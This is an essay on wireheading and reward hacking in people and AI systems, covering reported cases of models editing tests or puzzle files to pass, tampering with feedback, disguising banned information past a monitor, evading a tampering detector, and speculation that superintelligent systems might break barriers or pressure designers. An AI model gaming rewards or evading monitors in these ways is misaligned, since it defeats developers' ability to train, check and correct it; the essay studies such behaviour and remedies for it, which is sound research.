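Reinforcement learning describes the beginning of these cases well. Olds's rats stepped on the pedal because it was under the opening, and Portenoy's patient was using her stimulator for pain. The current strengthened whatever they had just done, though neither had set out to find a shortcut. The current also bypasses the events that normally lead to reward, as in the narrow sense of wireheading. Rolls and colleagues found neurons in monkeys that responded both to rewarding stimulation and, when the monkey was hungry, to food, so the electrode seems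 to reach some of the same brain circuits as food.

The parallel is weaker once the behaviour is established. In a standard reinforcement learning program, reward is one number, and 10 points are worth the same whether they came from food or anything else. Olds found that hungry rats pressed faster for stimulation at some rewarding sites in the brain, while at others the rate depended on male hormones. One castrated rat pressed for a weak current when it had plenty of testosterone, but not for a current more than three times as strong when it had little. Across 16 animals, sites where hunger increased pressing tended to be ones where testosterone reduced it, and vice versa.

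Stimulation can also create the urge that it seems to satisfy. Mogenson and Cioê point out in *Central reinforcement* that stimulating rewarding sites can make animals eat and drink. A pulse of current may leave a rat more eager for the next one, whereas food usually reduces an animal's hunger. The basic theory of reinforcement learning has no mechanism by which receiving reward makes an agent hungrier for more. A programmer could add one, but it would model something other than the reward signal.

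Redish's model also differs from the usual picture of an AI that sets its own reward to the maximum. If a program fixed its reward at 100, it would soon learn to expect 100, its prediction error would fall to 0, and its estimate of the reward would stop rising. In Redish's model, the drug acts on the prediction error itself, so the agent's estimate keeps rising. A program could have this fault only if something interfered with the learning rule, not just with the reward.

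Portenoy's patient is the hardest case to fit into the theory. She tampered with her stimulator to make it stronger, as a planning agent might, but she also asked others to keep it away from her. A program that only maximises its points would have no reason to ask for that. She seems to have judged her behaviour by a standard that the stimulation did not change, even while she kept adjusting the device.

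## Whose intention decides whether a reward was gained the wrong way?

Suppose the developers of an AI invite someone to help test it. The tester presses a button whenever the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on that button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. Armstrong called this a clear case of wireheading. He then replaced the tester with a meddlesome government inspector. The developers only want the inspector to press the button and leave, so when the same software uses the same trick, it does exactly what they wanted.

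The press was a proxy for good behaviour with the tester but the goal itself with the inspector, so Armstrong described obtaining it by trickery in the inspector's case as "efficiency". He concluded that wireheading exists only relative to a goal. To tell whether an AI was wireheading, someone who had read its code and watched everything it did would still have to ask the developers what they wanted. He suspected the same applied to three other problems in AI safety: getting an AI to learn people's values, to have little impact on the world, and to accept correction. In his view, designers can't solve any of them without specifying at least some of their own preferences.

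This makes wireheading relative to a goal, but once the goal is fixed, whether the AI achieved it is a matter of fact. Deciding whose goal to use is harder, because the example involves the government as well as the developers. The government sent the inspector to find out whether the AI was safe, and by that standard his approval is worthless. The broad definition refers to what the reward was meant to encourage, which suggests using the goal of whoever set up the reward. The developers set up the AI's reward, so the AI is not wireheading. But the government also rewards the developers, by letting them carry on, and they used the AI to gain that reward by deceiving the inspector, so the developers are wireheading.

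### Money, marks, reviews and handbags

Yampolskiy did not spell out whose goal each of his human examples betrays, but his descriptions usually suggest an answer.

| Case | Reward | Intended goal | Whose intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit money | What the notes will buy | Producing goods and services | Society's |
| Academic cheating | Marks, and the funding and jobs they lead to | Understanding the subject | The school's |
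| Paid reviews | Sales | Improving the product | The shop's and its customers' |
| Counterfeit goods | The price of a famous brand | Investing in quality and reputation | Society's, through trademark law |
| Contraception | Sexual pleasure | Having children | Evolution's |
| Pornography | Sexual pleasure | Having children, or finding a partner | Evolution's, or the person's own |

Forgers violate the state's intention that only its own notes circulate, which shopkeepers rely on when they accept them. This intention is narrower than wanting people to get money only by producing something. Heirs and lottery winners also get money without producing anything, but their money isn't counterfeit.

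Students who bribe teachers or copy assignments go against the school's intention, but not necessarily their own. If a student only ever wanted the certificate, cheating gets him what he wanted, so he is wireheading only by the school's standard. A student who hopes to speak French but copies her exercises to get home early is wireheading by both standards.

Yampolskiy objects to paid reviews because sellers buy favourable publicity instead of improving what they sell. The same is true of much ordinary advertising, but customers expect an advertisement to come from the seller and a review to come from someone independent. If the product is excellent, the paid reviews may lead customers to something they like, but the reviews would have been just as favourable if the product were bad.

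Counterfeit goods can involve several intentions at once. The maker of a fake designer handbag collects part of the brand's high price without having spent years building its reputation. A customer who thinks the bag is genuine has been cheated, but not one who knowingly pays $20 for a fake because she wants a bag that looks expensive. But if she carries it to impress friends who admire wealth, she gains their admiration by pretending to be rich.

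Yampolskiy's general complaint that these practices harm society depends on scarcity. He writes that if machines could supply almost unlimited wealth, people who chose a life of artificial bliss would no longer be a burden on anyone, and others would object to them less. This reasoning applies to forgery but not to contraception, which many governments have encouraged.

### Teachers who changed the answers

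Teachers and administrators, like pupils, can benefit from good test results. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. They had pupils' individual answers to the city's annual reading and mathematics tests from 1993 to 2000.

They looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall, because pupils whose teacher has corrected their answers have not learned anything that would help them the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by their average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated:

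fluctuation = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a good teacher produced the same initial gain and the pupils made average progress the next year, the class would score 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. For example, many pupils in a weak class might give the same correct answers to several hard questions in a row, or a class might do well on hard questions but miss easy ones.

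Suspicious answers and large score fluctuations can each appear by chance. The two were only weakly related in most classrooms, but the frequency of large fluctuations rose sharply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed this excess to cheating. Depending on their cutoffs for "suspicious" and "large", they estimated that 3.4–5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests in a given year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method detected fewer than 60% of simulated cases in which they corrected six answers for half the pupils in a class. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who had raised scores by the same amount.

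In spring 2002, the city let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the ordinary test. These are the results for reading, as gains since the previous year on the test's standard scale:

| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Weak teachers suspected of cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 |
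| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average gain across the city on the ordinary test was 14.3. The classes most likely to have cheated therefore appeared to have made twice the usual progress, when they had really made slightly less than usual. The retest was only a proxy for how well the children could read, but their teachers could not alter it.

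Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how a child was getting on. The city then introduced two rules. The first put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and the city could close a school that failed to improve and dismiss or reassign its staff. The second required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score before moving up. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, one rule raised the probability of cheating on a particular test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. Both increases are large compared with the overall rate of 1.1%. Classrooms equally far above average, which had little to fear from either rule, showed no significant change.

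Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Those who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined several grades, where the teacher had to handle two versions of the test.

Yampolskiy quotes a later book in which Levitt and Stephen Dubner write that teachers became collaborators in cheating when their salaries depended on scores. But the Chicago rules did not directly affect teachers' pay, and the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the study, so a fairly remote threat was apparently enough to prompt cheating.

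Jacob and Levitt excluded some behaviour that might look like cheating. The test had no penalty for wrong answers, and in many classes almost every pupil's answer sheet ended with a long row of the same letter. The researchers thought that teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so. They left this out partly because a teacher could defend it as good test-taking strategy. Pupils have a reason to guess when wrong answers carry no penalty, but whoever set the test presumably did not want teachers to fill in the answers.

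### Evolution as the designer

Contraception does not cheat any institution, so it belongs on Yampolskiy's list only if evolution counts as the designer of sexual pleasure. But natural selection is just the process by which inherited traits become more common if they lead to more surviving offspring, so it has no intention that contraception could violate.

The metaphor can still describe something real. People enjoy sex at least partly because ancestors who enjoyed it left more descendants, which is a historical fact rather than an observer's opinion. Biologists say in the same sense that the heart is for pumping blood. Natural selection also removes some faulty reward systems, as a designer would. Yampolskiy notes that the brain has to balance its rewards, because a person for whom satisfying hunger counted too much would start chewing on his own arm. According to Reducing Suffering's *How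 likely is wireheading*, many organisms can fake their own reward signals, but evolution works against this. An animal that could make itself feel full without eating would leave few young, much as an engineer might scrap a robot that covered its camera. The metaphor therefore helps explain why certain things are pleasant, and why inventions such as artificial sweeteners can provide the pleasure without what used to come with it.

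A drawback of the metaphor is that, used consistently, it applies to almost everybody. One reader of Heinisch's definition decided that diet soda, junk food and birth control all made people wireheads. He had read that a man could hire a surrogate mother in India to bear his child for $10,000, and asked himself why he was not spending all his money this way. He concluded that he must already be too much of a wirehead. Heinisch replied that he was one if he considered genetic fitness to be his true utility function. Hardly anyone does. Judged by genetic fitness, adopting a stranger's child is usually a mistake, and a fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm is a great success.

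The metaphor also implies that someone has reason to complain, as a shopkeeper does about a forged note, but nobody can complain on natural selection's behalf. Even the supposed goal is uncertain. If sex evolved partly because it kept parents together while they raised their children, sex with contraception still serves part of its function.

Pornography is a less clear case because it can also conflict with the viewer's own goals. Tyler, who named "the pornography problem", argued that the example didn't depend on evolution. People say they want a partner, and pornography imitates some of the sensations of having one without bringing them any closer to it. Another reader answered that people also want sexual pleasure for its own sake, and most would drop pornography at once for a real partner. On this view, pornography gives them part of what they want, and they know it doesn't give them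 the rest. Tyler responded that nearly any such example could be defended this way. Someone might say that people who watch the sitcom *Friends* are learning about social interaction, when in Tyler's view they are giving themselves a fake social life.

Yampolskiy also counts television, books, films and video games as wireheading, and calls them delusion boxes. He says they satisfy the viewer's reward function but not an external observer who wants utility in the real world. The viewer's employer might be such an observer during working hours, but someone reading a novel on holiday normally has no such observer to satisfy.

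### Divided people and undivided machines

In a reply to Heinisch's definition, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out a difference between the usual human and machine examples. In a human wirehead, one part of the personality, usually one that wants simple pleasure, gets what it wants at the expense of parts that want things in the outside world. A wireheading AI has no such conflict, because it does exactly what its definition requires. Its behaviour counts as wireheading only because its programmers intended something else.

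The distinction separates cases that Yampolskiy groups together. Portenoy's patient, who begged others to limit her access to her brain stimulator, acted against one of her own wishes. A couple who use contraception because they want sex but not a baby have no such conflict. Another reader observed that the couple resemble Yudkowsky's AI, with natural selection in place of the programmers.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Gordon Seidoh Worley argued that people who take heroin often know the harm it will do them and choose to feel good anyway. He said that to them this feels like getting what they want, and that it looks like wireheading only to someone who disapproves of their values. Armstrong mostly agreed, but noted that addicts may at other times prefer not to have heroin. He called himself an addict of much more minor things, such as news, and said he had done things that he knew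 before, during and after he did not want to do. Worley's account can explain people who change their minds, but it does not easily explain someone who never wanted to do the thing.

One of Heinisch's readers suggested that when desires conflict, as they do in addicts who cry while injecting themselves, the ones a person endorses should count as the true ones. He admitted that the test has exceptions because people may adopt foolish or dangerous ideals, and the urges they disown may then protect them. If a man has resolved to work 100 hours a week but keeps sneaking off to play with his children, the test would count his time with them as wireheading.

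People can also be mistaken about what they want. The same reader imagined a man who loves his family but believes he values their safety only because it makes him happy. A mad scientist offers him two options. He can have his family killed and be brainwashed into believing they are alive, or have them receive a billion dollars and be brainwashed into believing they are dead. Either way, he will forget making the choice. If he picks the first option because it will leave him happy, he has wireheaded, judged by what he actually values, even though he will never find out.

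Yudkowsky's description of machines fits an AI whose programmers have written down its goal. Nobody writes down a language model's goal, and different parts of its training may reward different things, such as keeping promises and passing tests. Such a model might be divided somewhat as a person is. Inconsistent behaviour alone would not show this, because the model might have learned to act differently in different situations.

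### Pleasure without a function

David Pearce objected to the idea that such pleasures are counterfeit. Damaged nerves can cause severe pain that does not warn the body of anything. The pain is just as bad even though it is useless, and nobody would call it inauthentic. He asked why bliss without a signalling function should be any less good.

Pleasure can be both a signal and an experience, and Pearce's argument concerns the experience. A drug that makes a starving man feel full gives him a false signal, which may kill him, but the feeling of fullness is as real as any other. Forged money is worth something only while people believe in it, whereas a pleasant feeling can stay pleasant after someone finds out what caused it. "Counterfeit utility" therefore fairly describes the starving man's signal, but it does not show that his feeling was worthless while it lasted.

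Pearce also made the accusation of counterfeiting against evolution. He suggested that wealth, power, status and attractive partners seem valuable in themselves because being drawn to them tended to spread people's genes. If so, the value people see in them is a counterfeit produced by evolution.

In his 2026 essay, Pearce argues that the comparison with AI fails because reward hacking requires an outside designer whose goal differs from the reward. Organisms have no such designer, he says, and their pleasure is their own evaluation of how they are doing, so nobody loses anything if they raise it. This is a good answer to objections based on what pleasure evolved to do, but it does not address conflicts within a person. A mother may want her children to be safe and also want to feel that they are, and a drug can give her only the feeling.

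Pearce accepts that a good life includes relationships, knowledge and achievement. He says he would only make ordinary experience less unpleasant and leave everything else alone. He compares this to curing malaria, which nobody calls wireheading on the grounds that health is just a proxy for a good life. He concedes that a genetic change would count as wireheading if it increased people's enjoyment but removed their motivation to do anything.

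Others expect bliss to make people more energetic. Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous writer who thought that wireheads might be more productive than everyone else because pleasure and motivation are closely related. Portenoy's patient, who became almost completely inactive, is a counterexample, though her stimulator was built to treat pain.

*Wireheading Done Right*, another defence of engineered bliss, asks whether people could wirehead themselves in a way they would not regret. It rules out amphetamines and traditional opioids because their effects weaken with use and withdrawal feels like the opposite of the original pleasure. It also warns that energetic, excited pleasure makes people want more of whatever they were doing at the time. On methamphetamine, people may repeat one enjoyable task for tens of hours. Someone who normally saves for retirement may also stop thinking of their retired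 self as the same person.

Regret is a reasonable test for a night's drinking, but not for a change that alters what a person can regret. Someone made permanently content by an operation may not mind having lost her friends. Hibbard avoided this problem by judging methamphetamine according to the values he had before taking it. But applied to everything, his approach would also reject becoming a parent or moving abroad whenever the experience would give someone values she does not yet hold.

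### Would anyone choose the experience machine?

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a thought experiment that tests whether people want anything besides pleasant experiences. The machine's user lives a pleasant virtual life and believes it is real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use it. If they would refuse, they must care about something the machine cannot give them, such as contact with reality, and its pleasures would be counterfeit by their own standard.

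Many philosophers have treated this as a decisive argument against the view that only mental states affect how well a life goes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a more recent trend of questioning whether it is decisive.

Most people do refuse. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original scenario to first-year students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. But their answers do not show why. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the choice. He asked people to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and offered them the chance to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

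| What people learned about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

In the prison version, people had to choose between reality and comfort, and a large majority chose comfort. The Monaco version is more puzzling because half chose to stay. Someone who valued reality should have left, and so should someone who wanted only pleasure, if a rich artist's life would be more enjoyable than the life they knew. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. If people prefer whatever life they already have, many may refuse Nozick's machine for that reason, whether or not they care about reality.

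Only 24 people answered the prison version, and Weijers warns that differences between the groups may account for some of the gap between his 84% and De Brigard's 13%. *Experience machine experiments* also cites Basil Smith's argument that people may choose to stay because they want to keep their existing relationships, which could be a rational preference. Weijers accepts that this may have exaggerated the apparent bias, but thinks status quo bias still had a noticeable effect. Other critics say that trained philosophers judge such cases better than survey participants do.

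De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that aversion to risk may put people off the machine. He points out that some users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences. This is weaker support than it seems, because those users know the world is virtual and many of the people they meet there are real.

Weijers tried to write a fairer scenario, in which people advise a stranger called Boris. In a 2011 survey, 60% of participants said Boris should connect to the machine when the scenario was designed to neutralise the status quo, compared with 48% when it was not. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. After further experiments, he concluded that his least biased version gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter.

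Even a reliable majority would not show whether a particular user of the machine was wireheading by her own standard. De Brigard's three participants who preferred a real prison seem to value reality very highly, and for them the machine's pleasures would be a poor imitation of what they wanted. Someone who understood the offer and wanted only a pleasant life would get one. Once inside, neither could tell that anything was missing, so we can judge only by what each wanted before connecting.

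## Does any one remedy work against every kind?

A remedy that prevented every kind of wireheading would be a good reason to use one word for all of them. Readers of Armstrong's and Gao's posts disagreed about whether such a remedy exists.

The dispute under *Defining AI wireheading* was about whether a reward that matches the real goal would cure every kind. A perfect and permanent match would, by definition, because the robot could then get reward only by producing the intended outcome. But this only describes what a remedy should achieve. The other suggestion, to use several rewards with diminishing weight, was more practical. Suppose the cleaning robot could earn at most 3 points each from its camera, the weight of dirt in its bin and its owner's rating. Covering the camera would then earn it 3 points instead of 9, which would reduce the incentive to cheat but not remove it.

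A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* claimed that "model-based AI" solves all three kinds of tampering on Gao's list. Such an agent judges plans by its current values, as do some of the designs that Everitt and colleagues analysed. An agent that values clearing rubbish would therefore reject any tampering that left the rubbish where it is.

A reply objected that this depends on what the agent values. If its values came from a language model such as GPT-3, it might approve of a plan to type a command that would make it feel amazingly good. It might also tamper with its reward to protect its present values from further training. Yampolskiy instead doubted that the agent's predictions would be accurate enough. An agent that judged changes to itself with 99% accuracy would still misjudge one in 100, and he expected a machine that made trillions of decisions a second to go astray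 almost immediately. Few of those decisions would be about changing itself, so "immediately" is an exaggeration, but one serious mistake could be enough to lead it astray.

Even if the commenter was right, the claim covers only tampering, because such designs do not prevent gaming.

### Rewarding the right thing

The obvious remedy for gaming is to correct the reward. The boat in CoastRunners would have had less reason to circle if it had earned points for progress around the course. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this "patching" in *MONA* and say developers deal with most reward hacking this way. Patching works only if someone can recognise the bad behaviour.

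*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes correcting the reward that a language model has learned from human feedback by first separating it into a clean part and a part that encourages hacking. With ChatGPT's goblins, the hacking part would be the extra score for mentioning mischievous creatures. Developers could then train the model on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or set a limit on the hacking part and raise the penalty whenever the model exceeds it. They could also generate several answers to each question and keep those that score well for legitimate reasons. All four options depend on separating the parts correctly.

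In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in the television game *Countdown*. It received one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checked its answer, and it could edit both. Its reward depended on whether the test passed. A separate check against the original puzzle, which played no part in training, showed whether the model had solved it.

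Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is common practice, and about 1.2% of these cheated. That is fewer than 200 examples, but it was enough to change what several models learned afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat when it went straight into reinforcement learning. After imitating the examples first, it cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. The researchers then tried these remedies on it:

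| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cheating examples beforehand | Near 0 | About 78% |
| Give less reward for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Tell the model not to change the tests | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Tell it so more strictly | Below 20% | 0% |
| Tell it to cheat during training only | Below 20% | Fell, then partly recovered |

The strict instruction therefore stopped the cheating without producing a model that could do the task.

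The penalty reduced the reward for a successful cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. An honest attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. When cheating earned 0.75, a model that only maximizes expected reward should cheat on any puzzle it has less than a 75% chance of solving. When cheating earned 0.25, that threshold fell to 25%. The larger penalties worked better, as this suggests.

Penalties require a way to detect cheating. Detection was easy here because every cheat changed a file, so comparing the files before and after would reveal it. The same comparison would miss a program that gamed the test without editing it.

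A penalty can apply to either kind, given a suitable detector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties and other remedies in two settings. In one, a model could overwrite the tests for its code, which is tampering. In the other, it earned part of its reward for agreeing with users in medical conversations, which is gaming, because the flawed reward worked as written. According to the abstract, the best remedies performed about as well as training in a setting the model could not hack.

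### Moving the measurement out of reach

Lenat dealt with Eurisko's self-serving changes by separating the code that judged its results from the code it could modify. Eurisko could then no longer change its scoring to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries. Yampolskiy notes that nature does something similar, since people and animals normally have no direct access to the nerve cells behind their rewards. Olds's rats, for example, could stimulate themselves only after surgery.

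Khalifa and colleagues recommend the modern equivalent, which is to let a model write its solution but not the test. In their results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by changing the test, so a read-only test would have stopped nearly all of its cheating. It would not have stopped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model that had learned to cheat without any examples. That model never touched the test and always cheated by changing the target in the puzzle file to a number it could reach. To prevent that as well, the grader needs its own copy of the puzzle.

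Putting a barrier around the grader does not correct a bad reward. The boat, for example, earned its points under rules it could not change. But barriers can prevent some gaming if they hide something other than the grader. When Gui removed later versions of the software from his test environment, his models kept looking for the official solution but could not find it.

Yampolskiy expected barriers to work for early AI systems but to backfire with superintelligent ones, which might break through them, get help from someone else or put pressure on their designers. A superintelligent system might also be less capable if it could not examine its own reward function. Barriers are also difficult to use when the measurement is a person's opinion, because a judge cannot be both useful to an agent and completely out of its reach.

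### Approval for an action not taken

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, looked for a training method that would work even if the agent could influence every source of feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action that corrupts the feedback gets credit for the corrupted score. In decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions independently. It carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other, and only the action it asked about becomes more or less likely.

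Suppose the cleaning robot is equally likely to clean or to cover its camera. Its owner gives 6 points to cleaning and 0 to covering, but covering the camera adds 9 points to whatever score arrives next. An ordinary robot gets 6 for cleaning and 9 for covering, so it learns to cover. With decoupled approval, the scores are:

| Robot asks about | Score if it cleans | Score if it covers | Average |
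|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 6 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Covering | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

The extra 9 points go to both questions equally often, so cleaning keeps its lead of 6 and the robot learns to clean.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of action k in state s, and let c be whatever the tampering adds. The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy π to make k more likely. On average, the change in the policy is proportional to

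E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is 0, because the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to 1. The tampering therefore drops out, however large c is.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

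| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| True reward, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The ranges cover two learning algorithms. The agent that directly received its true reward gained nothing by disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, so 6% may be roughly the rate of accidents. The figures come from very few training runs, and the ordinary agents varied by about 20% between runs, so the difference between 78% and 84% means little.

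The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to tamper without setting off the detector, and did so in 46% of episodes. Khalifa and colleagues' penalties probably worked better because a changed file is much easier to recognise than a suspicious movement.

The proof assumes that tampering raises the scores of all actions equally, so it would not cover a trick that made the supervisor approve of that trick in particular. It also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. The experiment guaranteed this by calculating approval with a program that had learned from the true reward. A real owner who sees no harm in pushing dirt behind the sofa will approve of it, and the robot will learn to do it. Decoupled approval therefore does not prevent gaming. It may also make accurate judgement harder, because people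 have to assess actions whose results they never see.

### One step at a time

In that experiment, most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions tampered in 18–26% of episodes instead of 78%, because it optimized only the approval for its current action. It pushed the blocks if they were in its way but did not seek them out.

Farquhar and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, built a method around this effect and called it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of present and expected future rewards. A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

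present reward + approval,

where the approval is a judge's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the judge. For example, the cleaning robot covers its camera in step 1 and collects its points in steps 2 to 10. Under MONA, those later points do not count when it learns what to do in step 1, so it has no reason to cover the camera unless its owner approves.

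The researchers tested MONA in three settings:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a task and then a program, and its reward for the program depended on its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better ones. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.
- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality in a disguised form that the monitor missed. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.
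- **Boxes and a camera.** A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. Each box earned 1 point and each step cost 0.01, so the second box was worth up to 99 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

The camera case is tampering, and the loan case is closer to gaming, since the model exploited gaps in the monitor without altering it. MONA helped with both because both tricks needed more than one step. It does not help with a trick that is rewarded immediately, whether the agent flatters a user in a single reply or sets its own reward counter in a single action. MONA would therefore not prevent the original form of wireheading, since the rat in Olds's box received the current as soon as it pressed the lever.

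The judge must also assess each action without seeing its outcome. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the loan model made the decision, disguised references to nationality reappeared.

An agent trained with MONA takes only steps a judge understands, so it will miss good ideas that look like mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues think such an agent would hardly ever find something like AlphaGo's Move 37. In 2025, they did not recommend MONA for existing systems and instead advised developers to monitor them more closely.

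### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed reward or training examples as they are and changes the instructions to match. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of bad behaviour with added instructions that asked for that behaviour, then removed the instructions after training. The idea is that a model trained to cheat when asked is less likely to learn to cheat in general.

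In their programming experiment, every training example cheated by writing in the answer that a visible test expected. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, the model still solved more problems correctly after this training than before, presumably because the examples also taught it how to write code and follow instructions. Instructions on unrelated matters worked much worse. The method also reduced false agreement with users, toxic replies, and a habit of rating restaurant reviews more highly if they mentioned ambience.

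The instruction's wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the method much less effective. Instructions that made the model misbehave more before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, so the comparison could not help in choosing one. According to Anthropic's post about the research, longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

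In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues independently found that such instructions can suppress unwanted traits. Both teams trained models on fixed examples. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model produces its own examples, and an instruction to cheat may make it produce more bad ones.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer puzzles than with penalties or clean examples. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares inoculation with ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Without any remedy, the model cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt it had trained with. After inoculation, it cheated between 23% and 45%, depending on which of four prompts it received. Each of these averages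 has a margin of at least 10 percentage points, so the three highest may not be real improvements. The paper's own method, which limits how training changes the model, reduced cheating under every prompt.

In Anthropic's earlier study of cheating in training, such permission reduced deception and sabotage. Other ways of conveying the message may not work, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finds that training on synthetic documents does not provide this protection. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* adds that inoculation may be no better than other changes to training when developers know only roughly what they want to prevent.

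*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that trains the model with labels describing how its work will be evaluated. Inoculation is meant to disconnect the model's later behaviour from the flawed part of the reward. Labelling is instead intended to teach the model how weak evaluation differs from strong, so that it behaves well under stronger oversight than it had in training. So far, the evidence for the method comes from only two deliberately small experiments.

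Inoculation can apply to both gaming, such as false agreement, and tampering, such as changing a test. But it works only on agents that can understand an instruction, and it leaves the reward as misleading as before. If the agent keeps learning from that reward after someone removes the instruction, the protection may not last.

### Controls on people

Yampolskiy counts enforcing rules against wireheading among the main benefits of organised society. His examples include laws on drugs and gambling, religious rules, and rehabilitation programmes. He doubts that outside rules would restrain intelligent machines very well, but thinks that a network of machines might police its own members. Such policing would be less reliable if the machines were copies of one model and had all learned the same shortcut.

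Chicago audited suspicious classrooms by retesting them, which exposed teachers who had tampered with answers. The retest was less useful against gaming, because a class could keep its gains through either good teaching or months of drilling for that type of test. Having someone other than the teacher give the test is like using a separate grader, and it has the same limits.

Laws against counterfeiting work like Khalifa and colleagues' penalty, because they make one kind of tampering less profitable if someone detects it. They do not affect people who get rich through a tax loophole. Governments usually deal with loopholes by rewriting the tax rules, the equivalent of correcting a reward. Legal systems treat tampering and gaming differently partly for fairness, since a person who followed the published rules can object to punishment in a way that a forger cannot.

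A test that is hard to fake protects against both copying and narrow drilling, because the easiest way to pass is to learn the skill. A student can copy French homework in five minutes, but to get through an hour's unscripted conversation with an examiner, she more or less has to learn French. Such tests take a lot of time, though, and a school that examined every pupil for an hour in every subject would have little left for teaching.

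People can set limits that keep a reward out of their reach. Portenoy's patient tried this with her stimulator, without lasting success. Such limits help only people who have a reason to resist, and the reward may weaken that reason. Yampolskiy suggests that people with a strong commitment to a cause are less likely to wirehead, and mentions Gandhi and Mother Teresa. Two examples are poor evidence, and any link could instead exist because addiction makes commitments harder to keep.

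### When a remedy for one kind reduces another

Protecting a measurement mostly helps against tampering, while correcting what it rewards mostly helps against gaming. MONA and inoculation prompting do not fit this division, but each has large gaps in coverage.

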